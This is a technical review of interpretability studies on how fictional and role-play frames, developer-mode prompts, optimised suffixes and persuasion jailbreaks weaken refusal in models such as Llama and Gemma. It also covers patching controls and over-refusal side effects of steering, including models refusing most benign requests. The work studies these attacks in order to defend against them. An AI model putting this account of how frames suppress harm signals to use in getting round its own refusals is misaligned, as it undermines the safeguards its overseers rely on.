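In step 3, g · v measures how quickly the divergence changes as the state moves along v, and (h_source − h) · v measures how far the patch would move the state in that direction. A feature scores well only if the model is sensitive to it and the two runs differ in it.

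Step 4 uses the single-direction patch from the section on alignment. This patch copies the source's value along v and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

In an invented example with two-entry vectors, h = (1, 2), h_source = (3, 1) and g = (−2, −1). For the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), g · v is −2 and the difference along v is 0.4, so the estimated change in the divergence is −0.8. For w = (1, 0), g · w is −2 and the difference is 2, so the estimate is −4. LOCA would choose w and change the state to (3, 2). The second entry stays the same because the second entry of w is zero.

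Feature directions usually aren't perpendicular to one another, so a second patch at the same token could disturb the first. LOCA prevents this by replacing the selected directions v₁, v₂, … with perpendicular directions q₁, q₂, … of length 1 that span the same space, then copying the source state along all of them:

h_new = h + Σ [q · (h_source − h)] q.

The estimates in step 3 are the same kind of approximation as attribution patching, so they can be wrong. Kumar and Ahuja compared 28,000 predicted changes in Llama with the actual ones and found a correlation of 0.81. The errors were largest at layer 3, where the most computation remains.

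### How many changes it takes

The test prompts came from a collection of 10,800 jailbreaks. Kumar and Ahuja kept the cases where a model refused the original request and answered the jailbreak, which left 225 for Llama and 438 for Gemma 3 (of which they tested 140). Some jailbreak methods succeed much more often than others, so the remaining cases represent the methods unevenly. Role-play is only one kind of attack among them, and the paper gives no separate results for fictional frames.

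| Model | Layers where LOCA worked | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | generally by layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | layer 36 onwards | 9 |

"Worked" refers only to the first-token measure. A case that never succeeded counts as 20 changes, so the average may not show that some cases succeeded easily and others never did.

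The methods of Lee and colleagues and of Yeo and colleagues often failed even after 20 changes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because both methods were designed to find features for steering across many tokens, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to choose individual tokens and to patch instead of steer. The result shows that the methods' rankings are poor at producing a short list of patches for one jailbreak, but it doesn't show that they fail at their original task.

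To find out why LOCA did better, Kumar and Ahuja tested two simpler versions on Gemma 2. One averaged the gradient over all tokens and ranked the patches once. The other scored each token separately but still ranked them only once. The full method beat both on every measure.

Averaging across tokens can make an important feature look irrelevant, because the feature may need to rise at one token and fall at another. If g · v is −2 at one token and +2 at another, the average is zero. Ranking features only once causes other mistakes. Two features that carry nearly the same information may both rank highly, even though the second adds little after the first. A feature may also matter only once another is in place, like an input to the AND circuit described earlier. Recomputing the gradients after each patch can reveal such a feature. This is more accurate and takes little extra time, about seven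 seconds instead of two for 20 changes.

### Which tokens LOCA chooses

LOCA patched different tokens at different depths. In Llama, it mostly patched tokens in the user's message at layer 3, showed no strong tendency at layer 7, and tended to patch the template tokens after the message at layer 15. Gemma 2 showed a similar shift. Both results fit the usual pattern in a sweep.

Kumar and Ahuja also sorted the tokens into words and punctuation. LOCA showed no preference in early layers but chose punctuation almost exclusively in middle layers. This shift is partly because they count every template token as punctuation. But LOCA still chose some punctuation marks within the message at these layers, so information relevant to refusal may not collect only at the template tokens. Prakash and colleagues likewise found that most of their refusal-related features had descriptions involving punctuation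 or programming, although they suspect that the texts used to describe the features may be partly responsible.

This analysis treats the harmful request and everything around it as one "message", so it doesn't distinguish between two possible effects of an early patch on a fictionally framed prompt. The patch could be undoing a change at the request or acting directly on the frame.

### How hard the features are to interpret

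Kumar and Ahuja examined one jailbreak in detail, which told Llama it was in a special developer mode. Two changes at layer 11 were enough to bring back the first word of the refusal. They strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmful requests at an answer-start token, and weakened a feature that normally responds to requests for code at a punctuation mark. They conclude that the attack suppressed a signal of harm and also made the request look like an ordinary programming task.

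The explanation at layer 3 is much less convincing. It took five changes, and the first weakened a feature that responds to generic text with no clear pattern. Another feature concerns newsletters and website cookies. LOCA selected a third feature at two tokens, and it responds to full stops in descriptions of chemical companies. The final change strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. If that label is right, the change should make refusal less likely, but Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted the feature.

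They attribute much of the difficulty to the autoencoders. Llama's features were easier to interpret than Gemma 2's, perhaps because Llama's autoencoder was trained partly on chat data and Gemma's only on general text. LOCA's patching method may add to the problem. A feature's label describes the texts on which the autoencoder assigns it a high strength f, but LOCA changes the state's projection v · h, which differs from f because many features can overlap with the same direction v. A patch may therefore restore refusal by altering something that the label doesn't describe.

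## Control runs that a patching result must pass

A patch both inserts the new state and deletes the old one. If refusal returns after a restoring patch, the inserted information may be irrelevant, because deleting the old state may have been enough. A good first control is therefore to repeat the patch with a source state from a benign request, which contains nothing to refuse.

### When a benign source works just as well

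In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon ran this control on two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), using an attack unrelated to fiction. Under the attack, the models refused at most 7% of harmful requests. Kwon then replaced the state at the start of the reply with the average state from plain harmful requests. Refusal returned in 100% of cases at seven of the eight layers tested, and in 97% at the other. The average state from benign requests produced exactly the same percentages, so these results don't show that the attack removes a signal of harm and the patch puts it back.

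Kwon concludes that inserting any state from the end of a prompt disrupts the attack, so the model goes back to refusing. Kwon also tried adding only the harm direction, which a probe uses to tell harmful requests from benign ones. This had a smaller effect, restoring refusal in 48% of 100 cases, but random directions of the same size restored it in only 14% on average.

The same thing could happen with framed prompts, because the harmful request is still in the context. Overwriting the answer-start tokens with almost anything might weaken the frame's influence enough for the model to refuse the request. Testing the patch on benign requests wouldn't rule this out. A model that had returned to its usual behaviour would answer those requests, so the patch would look selective even if it had only disrupted the frame.

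Chowdhury and colleagues copied states between versions of the same request, harmful into harmful and benign into benign. Their head and MLP results would be more convincing alongside patches from a benign source. Replacing three heads disturbs a model much less than replacing its whole state, so disruption is less of a concern with those patches, though still possible.

### What each source can rule out

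With framed prompts, a plain benign source leaves some ambiguity because it lacks both the harm and the frame. If it restores refusal, the patch may have disrupted the model, or it may have removed the frame's influence and let later layers read the harm from the request tokens. A framed benign source separates these explanations because it keeps the frame. The full set of sources for a patch into a framed harmful request is:

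| Source of the copied state | Harm | Fictional frame | What it suggests if refusal returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same framed harmful request | yes | yes | The code contains an error |
| The same harmful request, plain | yes | no | This is the result to explain |
| A different harmful request, plain | yes | no | The state needn't be specific to this request |
| The benign counterpart, plain | no | no | The copied state needn't contain information about harm |
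| The benign counterpart, framed | no | yes | Disruption alone can restore refusal |
| The same harmful request after non-fictional text of equal length | yes | no | A difference in length isn't needed for the patch to work |

Suppose the plain harmful source restores refusal in 90% of cases. If the plain benign source restores it in 10% and the framed benign source in 5%, the patch depends on information about harm. If the plain benign source restores it in 85% and the framed benign source in 5%, removing the frame's influence is nearly enough to restore refusal. If both benign sources restore it in about 90%, the result provides almost no evidence about either harm or fiction.

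Patching in a state from a different harmful request tests how general the copied signal is. If this works as well as the original patch, the state probably carries something like "this is harmful" or "refuse", as in the Llama 2 pie experiment. This control is easiest to run at the answer-start tokens, which are the same for every request. At the request tokens, the two requests would need to be the same length.

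The non-fictional source is the fifth prompt from the section on matched pairs, preferably the version that keeps the frame's closing instructions. If the plain source restores refusal and the non-fictional source doesn't, the plain source's effect may depend on the prompt's length or the closing instructions rather than on the fiction. The experimenter should also check that the model still refuses the non-fictional source prompt.

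The choice of prompts can reverse a component's apparent role. One early attention head in GPT-2 small is known to help the model choose the right name in a sentence by signalling that the other name appears twice. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the prompt instead of swapping names, patching made this head look harmful to the task. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern. An unnatural source or destination prompt can mislead a study of refusal in the same way.

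### Checking the patching code

Copying a run's own states back into it should leave the output exactly the same. If this identity patch changes the output, an earlier patch may have altered the stored states, or the hook (the code that intercepts an activation) may be changing more than it should. Chowdhury and colleagues included an identity patch in their tests of pathways between components.

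Kwon ran several other checks before the main experiments. Patching only the last token had to leave predictions at earlier tokens unchanged, since information can't flow backwards. A large edit also had to change the model's output, because otherwise a null result could mean that the hook wasn't working. When Kwon disabled attention heads one at a time, refusal never changed, but the next-token scores did, so the hook was working.

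On Phi-3-mini, one of ten checks failed. The model gave different outputs depending on whether the software stored keys and values or recalculated them, even with nothing patched. Kwon attributes this to low numerical precision. The failure is another reason to use the same settings for patched and unpatched runs.

An identity patch can't detect misaligned tokens. It copies each token's state to the same position in the same prompt, so it never uses the rule that matches plain tokens to framed ones. The closing-instructions test in the section on alignment checks that rule.

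### Random directions

Adding any large vector to the residual stream can disturb a model, so a meaningful direction has to outperform random ones of the same size. Kwon built each control by drawing a random vector z and removing its component along the harm direction d (scaled to length 1):

u = z − (z · d)d

Kwon then rescaled u to the length of the vector in the real test. Otherwise, the longer vector might have the larger effect simply because it disturbs the model more.

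The random directions varied widely. Of the 24 that Kwon tried, some restored no refusals and at least one restored 60%, more than the harm direction's 48%. In a second test at another layer, the harm direction restored 33% and the random directions averaged 16%, but four of the 24 restored more than the harm direction. The confidence intervals show that the harm direction beats the average random direction, not that it beats nearly all of them. If Kwon had tried only one or two random directions, they could have restored either more or fewer refusals than the harm direction.

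Random directions are also a weaker test than a benign source. Kwon subtracted the model's average state under the attack from its average state when it refuses, then added the difference to the attacked runs. This restored refusal in 74% of 100 new cases, while a random vector of equal length restored it in none. Kwon writes that this result passed the control that had undermined the whole-state patch, but that control used a real state from benign requests, whereas a random vector is unlike anything the model normally computes. The 74% is good evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't rule out that a difference computed from benign requests would work too.

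### Random heads

Chowdhury and colleagues compared each group of three selected heads in Llama with three random groups from the same layer. These are the changes in harmful compliance on the 258 reserved requests, in percentage points:

| Heads replaced | Scenario (layer 15) | Closing instructions (layer 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected group | −56.2 | −29.5 |
| Random group A | −37.2 | +14.3 |
| Random group B | +0.4 | +14.3 |
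| Random group C | +16.3 | +4.3 |

Random group A for the scenario reduced compliance by two thirds as much as the selected group did. By chance, it contains the selected head with the largest individual effect, which probably explains this result. If so, the result supports the claim that this head matters. Chowdhury and colleagues left group A out of their main plots for both segments and reported it separately. Because of the overlap, only two random groups remain as a clean control for the scenario heads.

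An overlap was quite likely. Each layer has 32 heads, so there are 4,960 possible groups of three, and 3,654 of them contain none of the three selected heads. A random group therefore has a 26% chance of including at least one selected head, and the chance of an overlap in at least one of three random groups is 60%. Drawing the controls from the other 29 heads would have avoided the problem.

Three random groups are also too few to show that a result is unusual. If the selected group were no different from a random one, it would have a 1 in 4 chance of producing the largest reduction. With 19 random groups, the chance would be 1 in 20. The scenario heads' result is probably not due to luck because the gap is so large, but more random groups would show how often other combinations of heads come close.

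Four of the five random head groups raised harmful compliance, by between 4.3 and 16.3 points, with 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. Replacing arbitrary heads can therefore change how often Llama complies, so a selected head's effect should lie well outside the range of effects from random heads, not just differ from zero.

The random groups match the selected ones in layer and number of heads, but their patches may change the residual stream by a different amount. Kwon faced a similar problem when blocking attention to particular tokens, because some tokens, such as those in the chat template, receive far more attention than others. Kwon therefore chose control tokens with the same total attention as the tokens under test. Blocking the tokens under test raised refusal from 3% to 24%, while blocking the control tokens gave 1%. The equivalent for heads would be to choose random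 groups whose patches add vectors similar in length to those added by patching the selected groups.

### Nearby layers

A claim about one layer needs a comparison with the same patch at neighbouring layers. The residual stream changes gradually, so patching the whole state at layer 12 should usually have a similar effect to patching it at layer 11 or 13, and a spike at a single layer is worth rechecking. But individual attention blocks and MLPs make separate contributions, so the effects of patching their outputs can differ sharply between neighbouring layers.

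In the role-play study's first search, these patches changed harmful compliance by the following numbers of points:

| Layer | Attention output, scenario removed | MLP output, closing instructions removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20.3 | −33.6 |
| 11 | +17.2 | 0.0 |
| 12 | −23.4 | +28.1 |
| 13 | −11.7 | −6.2 |
| 14 | −23.4 | +30.5 |
| 15 | −35.9 | +19.5 |
| 27 | −2.3 | +1.6 |
| 28 | +1.6 | +10.2 |

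The scenario's effect on attention is largest at layer 15, but four of the five layers before it also contribute, so it would be misleading to call layer 15 "the" location. The layer-10 MLP stands out more clearly, since no other MLP in the table reduces compliance by more than 6.2 points. However, two later MLPs increase compliance almost as much as the layer-10 MLP reduces it, so the closing instructions seem to change several MLPs in ways that partly cancel out.

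### Refusal of benign requests

An intervention that made a model refuse everything would look perfect if tested only on harmful requests. In Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, the shift away from the scenario also raised refusal of framed benign requests, by 33.5 points in Llama, 87.4 in Gemma, 13.9 in Qwen2.5 and only 0.3 in Qwen3.

Llama's 33.5 is an average of two layers that behaved very differently:

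| Layer | Frame | Change in refusal of harmful requests | Change in refusal of benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Military | +33.7 | +1.2 |
| 12 | Red-team | +28.7 | +0.4 |
| 13 | Military | +96.9 | +65.5 |
| 13 | Red-team | +77.5 | +67.1 |

At layer 12, the shift restored about a third of refusals and hardly affected benign requests. At layer 13, it restored far more but also made the model refuse most benign requests. Layer 12 therefore gives better evidence of an effect specific to harm, although layer 13 would look better if only harmful requests were tested.

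Gemma's refusals rose more for benign requests than for harmful ones, partly because refusals of harmful requests had less room to rise. In the military frame, for instance, the shift had already reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero.

Most of the answers lost in the 87.4 points weren't helpful. In the military frame, the judge labelled only 9.3% of Gemma's unedited replies to benign requests useful and 81.8% disrupted. After the shift at layer 21, Gemma refused every benign request, but the judge labelled 43.4% of the replies useful and only 26.0% disrupted. The judge counted a refusal as useful if it also offered substantive, safe help.

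The judge also labeled 32.2% of Gemma's unedited replies to benign requests as containing harmful content, averaged over both frames and layers, and 0.6% after the shift. If those labels are right, some of the new refusals prevented harmful content that nobody had asked for, and the 87.4-point figure overstates the loss of useful help. The figure is still strong evidence that the shift isn't specific to harmful requests, because a model that refuses every harmless request isn't responding to harm. In Llama's military frame, the layer-13 shift did reduce useful replies, by 35.3 points.

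A fairer test would use a prompt on which the model answers benign requests well. The role-play study's reverse patches use such a destination prompt, which contains the closing instructions but not the scenario. Copying the three scenario heads' outputs into that prompt lowered the share of useful replies to benign requests only from 65.1% to 64.0%. This suggests that replacing these heads does little general damage, although it doesn't test patching in the direction that restores refusal.

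### Damage to similar prompts

General ability tests can miss side effects that appear only on prompts resembling the harmful request. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for these effects. It calls its four interventions activation patching, but all are steering methods that push a model towards refusal, and none copies states from one run to another. The test would work just as well for patches between runs.

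The test uses 50 harmful requests for each tested model, all of which that model had answered. For each request, a language model wrote 29 variations. Nineteen were still harmful, five were benign but kept the request's structure, and five were benign but reused its most alarming words. After the intervention, the tested model should refuse the original request and its harmful variations and answer the ten benign ones.

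One method, CAST, lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by only 0.07 points, but the share of nearby benign prompts that Llama didn't refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. In Gemma, the MMLU score fell by 0.52 points and the share of benign prompts not refused fell from 98.8% to 76.8%. A method can increase refusal of harmful prompts without this much damage. AlphaSteer raised Qwen's refusal rate on the harmful prompts from 40.1% to 92.5%, while the share of benign prompts that Qwen didn't refuse fell only from 98.6% to 94.2%.

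The two kinds of benign prompt also reveal different mistakes. AlphaSteer made Llama refuse many benign prompts that had the same structure as a harmful request, but few that only shared its vocabulary. Testing only the second kind would have missed most of these refusals.

Canesse and colleagues count any reply other than a refusal as a success on benign prompts, so their score would miss the disrupted replies common in the role-play study. An experimenter who adapts the test to fictional frames should therefore also measure usefulness. They should run the benign variations both plain and inside the frame, since a patched model could still answer ordinary questions normally but refuse harmless fiction.

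### Finding components and testing them on different requests

A sweep selects the layers and heads with the largest effects, and some of those effects are large partly by chance. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore kept about half of their AdvBench pairs in reserve and split the rest equally between discovery and checking.

The reductions in harmful compliance, in percentage points, show where the early estimates were too high:

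| Component | Discovery (128 requests) | Discovery (32 selected requests) | Checking (128) | Reserved (258) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 15 (scenario) | 35.9 | 50.0 | 43.0 | 37.2 |
| MLP, layer 13 (scenario) | 23.4 | 34.4 | 18.0 | 23.3 |
| Attention, layer 12 (closing instructions) | 25.8 | 50.0 | 18.8 | 23.6 |
| MLP, layer 10 (closing instructions) | 33.6 | 65.6 | 33.6 | 33.3 |
| Three heads, layer 15 (scenario) | – | 81.2 | 55.5 | 56.2 |
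| Three heads, layer 12 (closing instructions) | – | 59.4 | 27.3 | 29.5 |

For the attention blocks and MLPs, the estimates from 128 discovery requests are very close to those from the reserved requests. Only the 32-request estimates are much higher, so how the researchers chose those 32 requests may explain most of the drop in the heads' effects too. Different judges labelled the discovery and reserved replies, so small differences between the columns mean little.

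The researchers had already used 230 of the 258 reserved pairs, either to measure internal states or to search for influential components, and their records aren't enough to confirm that the other 28 were unseen. A cleaner test would take requests from another collection and place them in a fictional frame written after the heads were chosen.

Kwon tested the harm direction more strictly by estimating it from 200 harmful requests and applying it to 100 others. The direction restored refusal in 42% of cases, compared with 48% in the original test and an average of 13% for six random directions. Overlap between the requests used to estimate the direction and those used to test it therefore explains little of the original effect.

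### Allowing for many comparisons

The role-play study's first component search covered eight layers, two types of component and six pairs of prompts, which makes 96 comparisons. Even if none of these components had an effect, the 95% intervals for about five of the comparisons would exclude zero by chance. The published intervals don't allow for this, as Chowdhury and colleagues state.

The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 96 comparisons, this makes each interval about 1.8 times as wide. The interval for the reduction from the three scenario heads would grow from 49.6–62.6 points to roughly 45–68, which still excludes zero. The 4.3-point increase from random group C in the closing-instructions test has a published interval of 0.4 to 8.2, but the wider interval would include zero. Many small effects in a large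 sweep would likewise no longer be distinguishable from zero.

### A checklist for reading a patching study

- Did the researchers repeat the patch with a benign source, both plain and framed?
- Does patching a run with its own states leave the output unchanged?
- Does the patch still work if the source prompt contains non-fictional text as long as the frame?
- How many random heads or directions did they try, and did those disturb the model as much as the real patch?
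- How large are the effects at neighbouring layers?
- Did the model give useful replies to framed benign requests before the patch, and does it still do so afterwards?
- Did the researchers choose the layers, heads and strengths without using the test requests, including in earlier analyses?
- How many comparisons did they make, and do the intervals allow for that number?

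## What the results say about why a fictional frame weakens refusal

Patching and steering experiments have found layers, tokens and heads where an edit makes a model refuse a framed request. They don't settle why the frame weakened refusal in the first place. There are at least four possible explanations:

1. *The model no longer recognises the harm.* The frame changes how the model represents the request, so nothing triggers refusal.
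2. *The harm doesn't reach the decision.* The model still represents the request as harmful, but the frame keeps this from influencing the start of the answer.
3. *Other instructions outweigh refusal.* The information about harm arrives, but instructions to stay in role or follow a format push more strongly towards answering.
4. *Any long or unusual context would do the same.* The fiction plays no special part.

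All four predict that refusal can return when an experimenter copies answer-start states from the plain run, because those states come after whatever the frame did. A successful patch there is therefore little help in choosing between them. They make different predictions when the experimenter patches the request tokens instead, or takes the answer-start states from a non-fictional prompt as long as the framed one:

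| Explanation | Plain states copied into the request tokens | Answer-start states from non-fictional text with the same closing instructions | Answer-start states from neutral text throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm not recognised | refusal returns | refusal returns | refusal returns |
| Harm doesn't reach the decision | little change | refusal returns | refusal returns |
| Instructions outweigh refusal | little change | little change | refusal returns |
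| Any long context | uncertain | little change | little change |

A null result at the request (first column) counts against the first explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model might represent the harm at the request and lose it during the closing instructions. To test the third explanation, the non-fictional text must also keep any instruction to play along that appears in the persona. No published study seems to have run all three patches on the same prompts, so the evidence for each explanation is mostly indirect.

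### Does the model still recognise the harm?

Two studies appear to disagree about why a fictional frame weakens refusal. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, conclude that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of harm. They tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts, mainly with four older chat models that are easy to jailbreak. They computed a harmfulness direction by averaging a model's internal states at the end of harmful questions and subtracting the average for harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. They then measured how closely the states for successful jailbreaks aligned with that direction.

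For most models, the similarity was clearly lower with a jailbreak than without one, but the size of the drop didn't match how well the attack worked. The largest drops came from attacks that add distracting tasks or ask for poems, which weren't the most successful. In Qwen1.5 14B, an attack that gives the model a villainous persona succeeded about 96% of the time, though the drop was fairly small. The similarity fell much less in MPT 7B than in the other models, although many of the attacks worked on it.

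*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reaches a different conclusion. It measures harm at the last token of the user's instruction, before the template tokens, by comparing the state h with the average states for harmful and harmless instructions:

harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

A positive score means that the state is closer to the harmful instructions. The following table gives the percentage of successful jailbreaks with a positive score:

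| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix after the request | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Persuasive rewriting of the request | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Template around the request | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

The templates are the closest of the three to fictional frames, because they leave the request in place. In both Llama models, the harm score stayed positive in every successful case. In Qwen2, it turned negative in almost half of them, so the first explanation could still be right for many prompts in that model. The positive scores in the Llama models may also reflect the templates rather than the requests. A template full of alarming language could give even a benign request a positive score, and the comparison doesn't include benign requests in the same templates.

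**Attack type** explains some of the disagreement. Persuasion changes the words of the request, and it is the attack that most often turned the harm score negative in the Llama models. This fits the pattern in *HARC*, where an attack that rewrites the request reversed the harmfulness signal and a role-play attack left it intact. But attack type can't be the whole explanation, because both studies tested optimised suffixes. Ball and colleagues found a reduced harmfulness signal for them, while the other study found that the harm score nearly always stayed positive. (They tested these suffixes on different models.)

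**Position** probably matters more. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* lists Ball and colleagues' work among studies that read the last template token, where states mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A successful jailbreak would then resemble a harmless request simply because the model is about to answer both. Ball and colleagues say they read the last instruction token, but they acknowledge a similar problem, since earlier work had linked the tokens that close the instruction to refusal. When they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. Smaller drops would be expected if some of the original drop reflected refusal, but averaging over many tokens could also dilute a real loss of harm recognition.

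They checked their direction by adding it to harmless questions, which made the models refuse, but a pure refusal direction would also pass that test. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses a test that better distinguishes harmfulness from refusal. After each instruction, the prompt asks whether the instruction could cause harm, and the model must answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions pushed Qwen2 towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, even though either can make a model refuse.

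The measure also differs. Suppose a model's harm score is +0.30 for a plain request and +0.05 inside a frame. Researchers who measure the drop will report that the frame suppresses the model's perception of harm, while those who look at the sign will report that the model still recognises it. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows whether +0.05 is enough to trigger refusal. To find out, an experimenter could copy the state at the end of the plain request into the framed run and see whether refusal returns.

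When a fictional frame repeats the request word for word, a loss of harm recognition seems unlikely to fully explain the weaker refusal, at least in Llama. The high request scores in the role-play study support this, although they are partly due to the unchanged wording. Frames may still reduce harm recognition somewhat, and the effect may vary by model, since Yeo and colleagues found that successful disguises weakened harm features much more in Gemma than in Llama.

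### Do all jailbreaks work in the same way?

Evidence about jailbreaks in general applies to fictional frames only if the attacks share a mechanism. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 jailbreak attempts based on 35 attack methods. They trained probes on the state at the last prompt token to predict whether an attempt would succeed. When the test prompts used the same attack methods as the training prompts, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% in three of the five models.

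For each of the ten most successful attack methods, they then trained the probes on data that excluded that method and tested them on it. In four of the five models, average accuracy was between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and type of probe, where random guessing would give 50%. Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. The fifth model, Ministral, averaged 74% to 79% and was the only one without explicit safety training.

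A probe can fail on a new attack even if the same feature determines success, because the new template may shift all the states by a similar amount and put them on the wrong side of the probe's boundary. Kirch and colleagues also say that there may be universal features their probes couldn't detect. Their result is a good reason not to assume that a finding about suffixes applies to stories, but it doesn't show that the two work differently.

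At first sight, Ball and colleagues found the opposite. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference between the model's internal states with and without the jailbreak, then subtracted this vector from the states during other successful attacks. In the four more vulnerable models, the success rate fell from 100% to an average of 14% or less, depending on the vector. Random vectors of the same size lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. Ball and colleagues suggest that different jailbreaks share a mechanism.

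These results are compatible if the attacks begin differently but all leave the model in a state from which it answers. Pushing that state back towards refusal could then stop any of them. When Ball's team removed the harmfulness direction from their vectors, the attacks' success rate after subtraction rose to between 30% and 48% in three of the four models. Much of the vectors' shared effect in those models therefore came from that direction, which may partly represent refusal. In MPT 7B the rate barely changed, so the vectors there must share something else.

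The same reasoning applies to patches at the answer-start tokens. If a patch there works on a fictional frame, a poem and a string of optimised characters, it probably acts on an end state that all three produce rather than on the way fiction produces it.

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer models away from harmful compliance on 100 plain requests. A linear probe reduced average compliance across the five models from 21.0% to 15.2%, while a small neural network probe reduced it to 4.8%. The request and answer-start scores, the harm score and the harmfulness direction are all linear, so they could miss part of what separates a successful attack from a failed one.

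### A blocked signal or a stronger instruction?

The second and third explanations are hard to tell apart because both leave the model's recognition of harm intact. Ball and colleagues mention both as possible reasons some attacks succeed with only a small drop in harmfulness. The role-play study's low answer-start scores seem to favour a blocked signal, but they partly reflect the reply the model is about to give, and they would also be low if an instruction had outweighed refusal in earlier layers.

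Patching individual components gives a clearer test. If the frame blocks the signal, components that promote refusal should be less active in the framed run, and replacing their outputs with those from the plain run should restore refusal. If an instruction outweighs refusal, those components should be about as active in both runs, so patching them would change little. Refusal would return only when the experimenter patched components that promote answering.

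The closest existing measurements suggest that a fictional frame weakens refusal differently in different models. Under the fictional-scenario attack in *JailbreakScope*, the main refusal head became nearly inactive in the two Llama models, which looks like a blocked refusal signal. In the other three models, it stayed fairly active alongside the compliance head, which looks more like a stronger push towards answering. Both interpretations are tentative without patching results for these heads.

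The results for partial frames rule out the simplest version of the third explanation. In the eight-version study by Chowdhury and colleagues, models still refused most requests that had only the closing instructions, so demanding a full answer in a set format isn't usually enough. The instructions work much better when the scenario gives the model a reason to follow them. Either a blocked signal or a stronger push could produce that pattern.

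There is less evidence on the fourth explanation, but the studies of harm recognition include one relevant control. Ball and colleagues built a vector from harmful requests translated into Italian, which made the prompts unusual but didn't work as an attack. This vector was much less similar to the vectors of successful jailbreaks than those vectors were to one another, so the successful jailbreaks share more than a change to the prompt. This doesn't exclude an effect of length, and the translation didn't keep the requests' original wording. The direct test is to use the equal-length preamble with and without the frame's closing instructions.

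### Is it the fiction that the patch changes?

Even if a scenario does something that neutral text doesn't, the cause may not be that the scenario is fictional. It may present the request as research, quote it, or assign it to someone else. Chowdhury and colleagues tested one such alternative with their swap between instructions to act and to analyse. These are the separate results for Llama's three scenario heads, with 32 requests per pair:

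| Copied from → into | Change in harmful compliance (points) | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out → analyse, first pair | −43.8 | 14 |
| Carry out → analyse, second pair | −59.4 | 19 |
| Carry out → analyse, third pair | −59.4 | 19 |
| One analysis wording → another | −12.5 | 4 |
| One analysis wording → another | +25.0 | 8 |

Patching random heads changed compliance by at most 3.1 points in the first three tests, so the selected heads matter. But rewording the analysis instruction had up to 57% of the effect of the smallest swap from action to analysis.

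A more basic problem with the large effects is that the copied outputs all came from runs that were about to end in refusal, so they may have carried a signal to refuse rather than the information that the prompt was an instruction to act. To separate these, the experimenter would need source prompts that differ in the instruction but get the same kind of reply, such as benign requests that the model answers under both instructions.

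This test also used work assignments rather than stories as frames, so copying states between them can't show whether a model treats a request differently because the events are invented.

Other research suggests that models do represent related distinctions. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". For each pair of categories, they subtracted the model's average internal state for one from its average for the other. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the resulting directions sorted new sentences at least as well as the probabilities the model gave them, and sometimes far better. Preliminary steering tests suggest that the directions also influence what the models write.

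However, fictional events can be possible, as in a crime novel or the four frames in the role-play study. Lepori and colleagues also used single sentences and didn't test refusal. Their directions could still help separate the effect of a story's fictional framing from that of impossible events. An experimenter could put the same request into a realistic story and a fantastical one, keeping the length and instructions the same, then check whether the model's refusals change with the shift along the probable–impossible direction.

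Another possible explanation is storytelling itself. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found attention heads, neurons and sparse autoencoder features whose activity rises with *narrativity*, the degree to which a text has the properties of a narrative. They found these components in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling selected neurons and features impaired the models' prediction of narrative texts more than that of other texts, and made the models' own writing less narrative.

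The narrative components aren't fiction detectors either, since a true account can be just as narrative as a novel. But an experimenter could replace only these components in a framed run of Llama 3.1 8B, which refusal studies often use. If refusal returned, the narrative form would be part of why the frame weakens refusal. If it didn't, even though the patch made the reply less story-like, the form probably wouldn't matter much.

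### Playing a role and reading a story

A fictional frame can have a model speak as a character or just continue a text about one. This difference may matter more than whether the events are invented. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal states of Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed conversations in which the model appeared to take on a role, such as a conscious being or a god.

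For questions about the topic of the conversation, answers that the model had represented as non-factual were now classified as factual, and vice versa. General science questions were mostly unaffected. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the classification switched back and forth as each side spoke. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and small in the 4-billion-parameter version.

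Explicit stories changed the classification much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it, and a story about a language model that becomes conscious changed it somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models adapt more to a role they seem to be playing than to an open pretence.

The comparison rests on two stories, and it is confounded by when the test question was asked. The model wrote each story at the user's request, and the question came after the story was over. In the conversations, the model was still in its role when the question came. A harmful request inside a fictional frame is closer to the conversations, because the frame still applies when the model answers. Asking the question from inside the story would show whether explicit fiction has a weaker effect.

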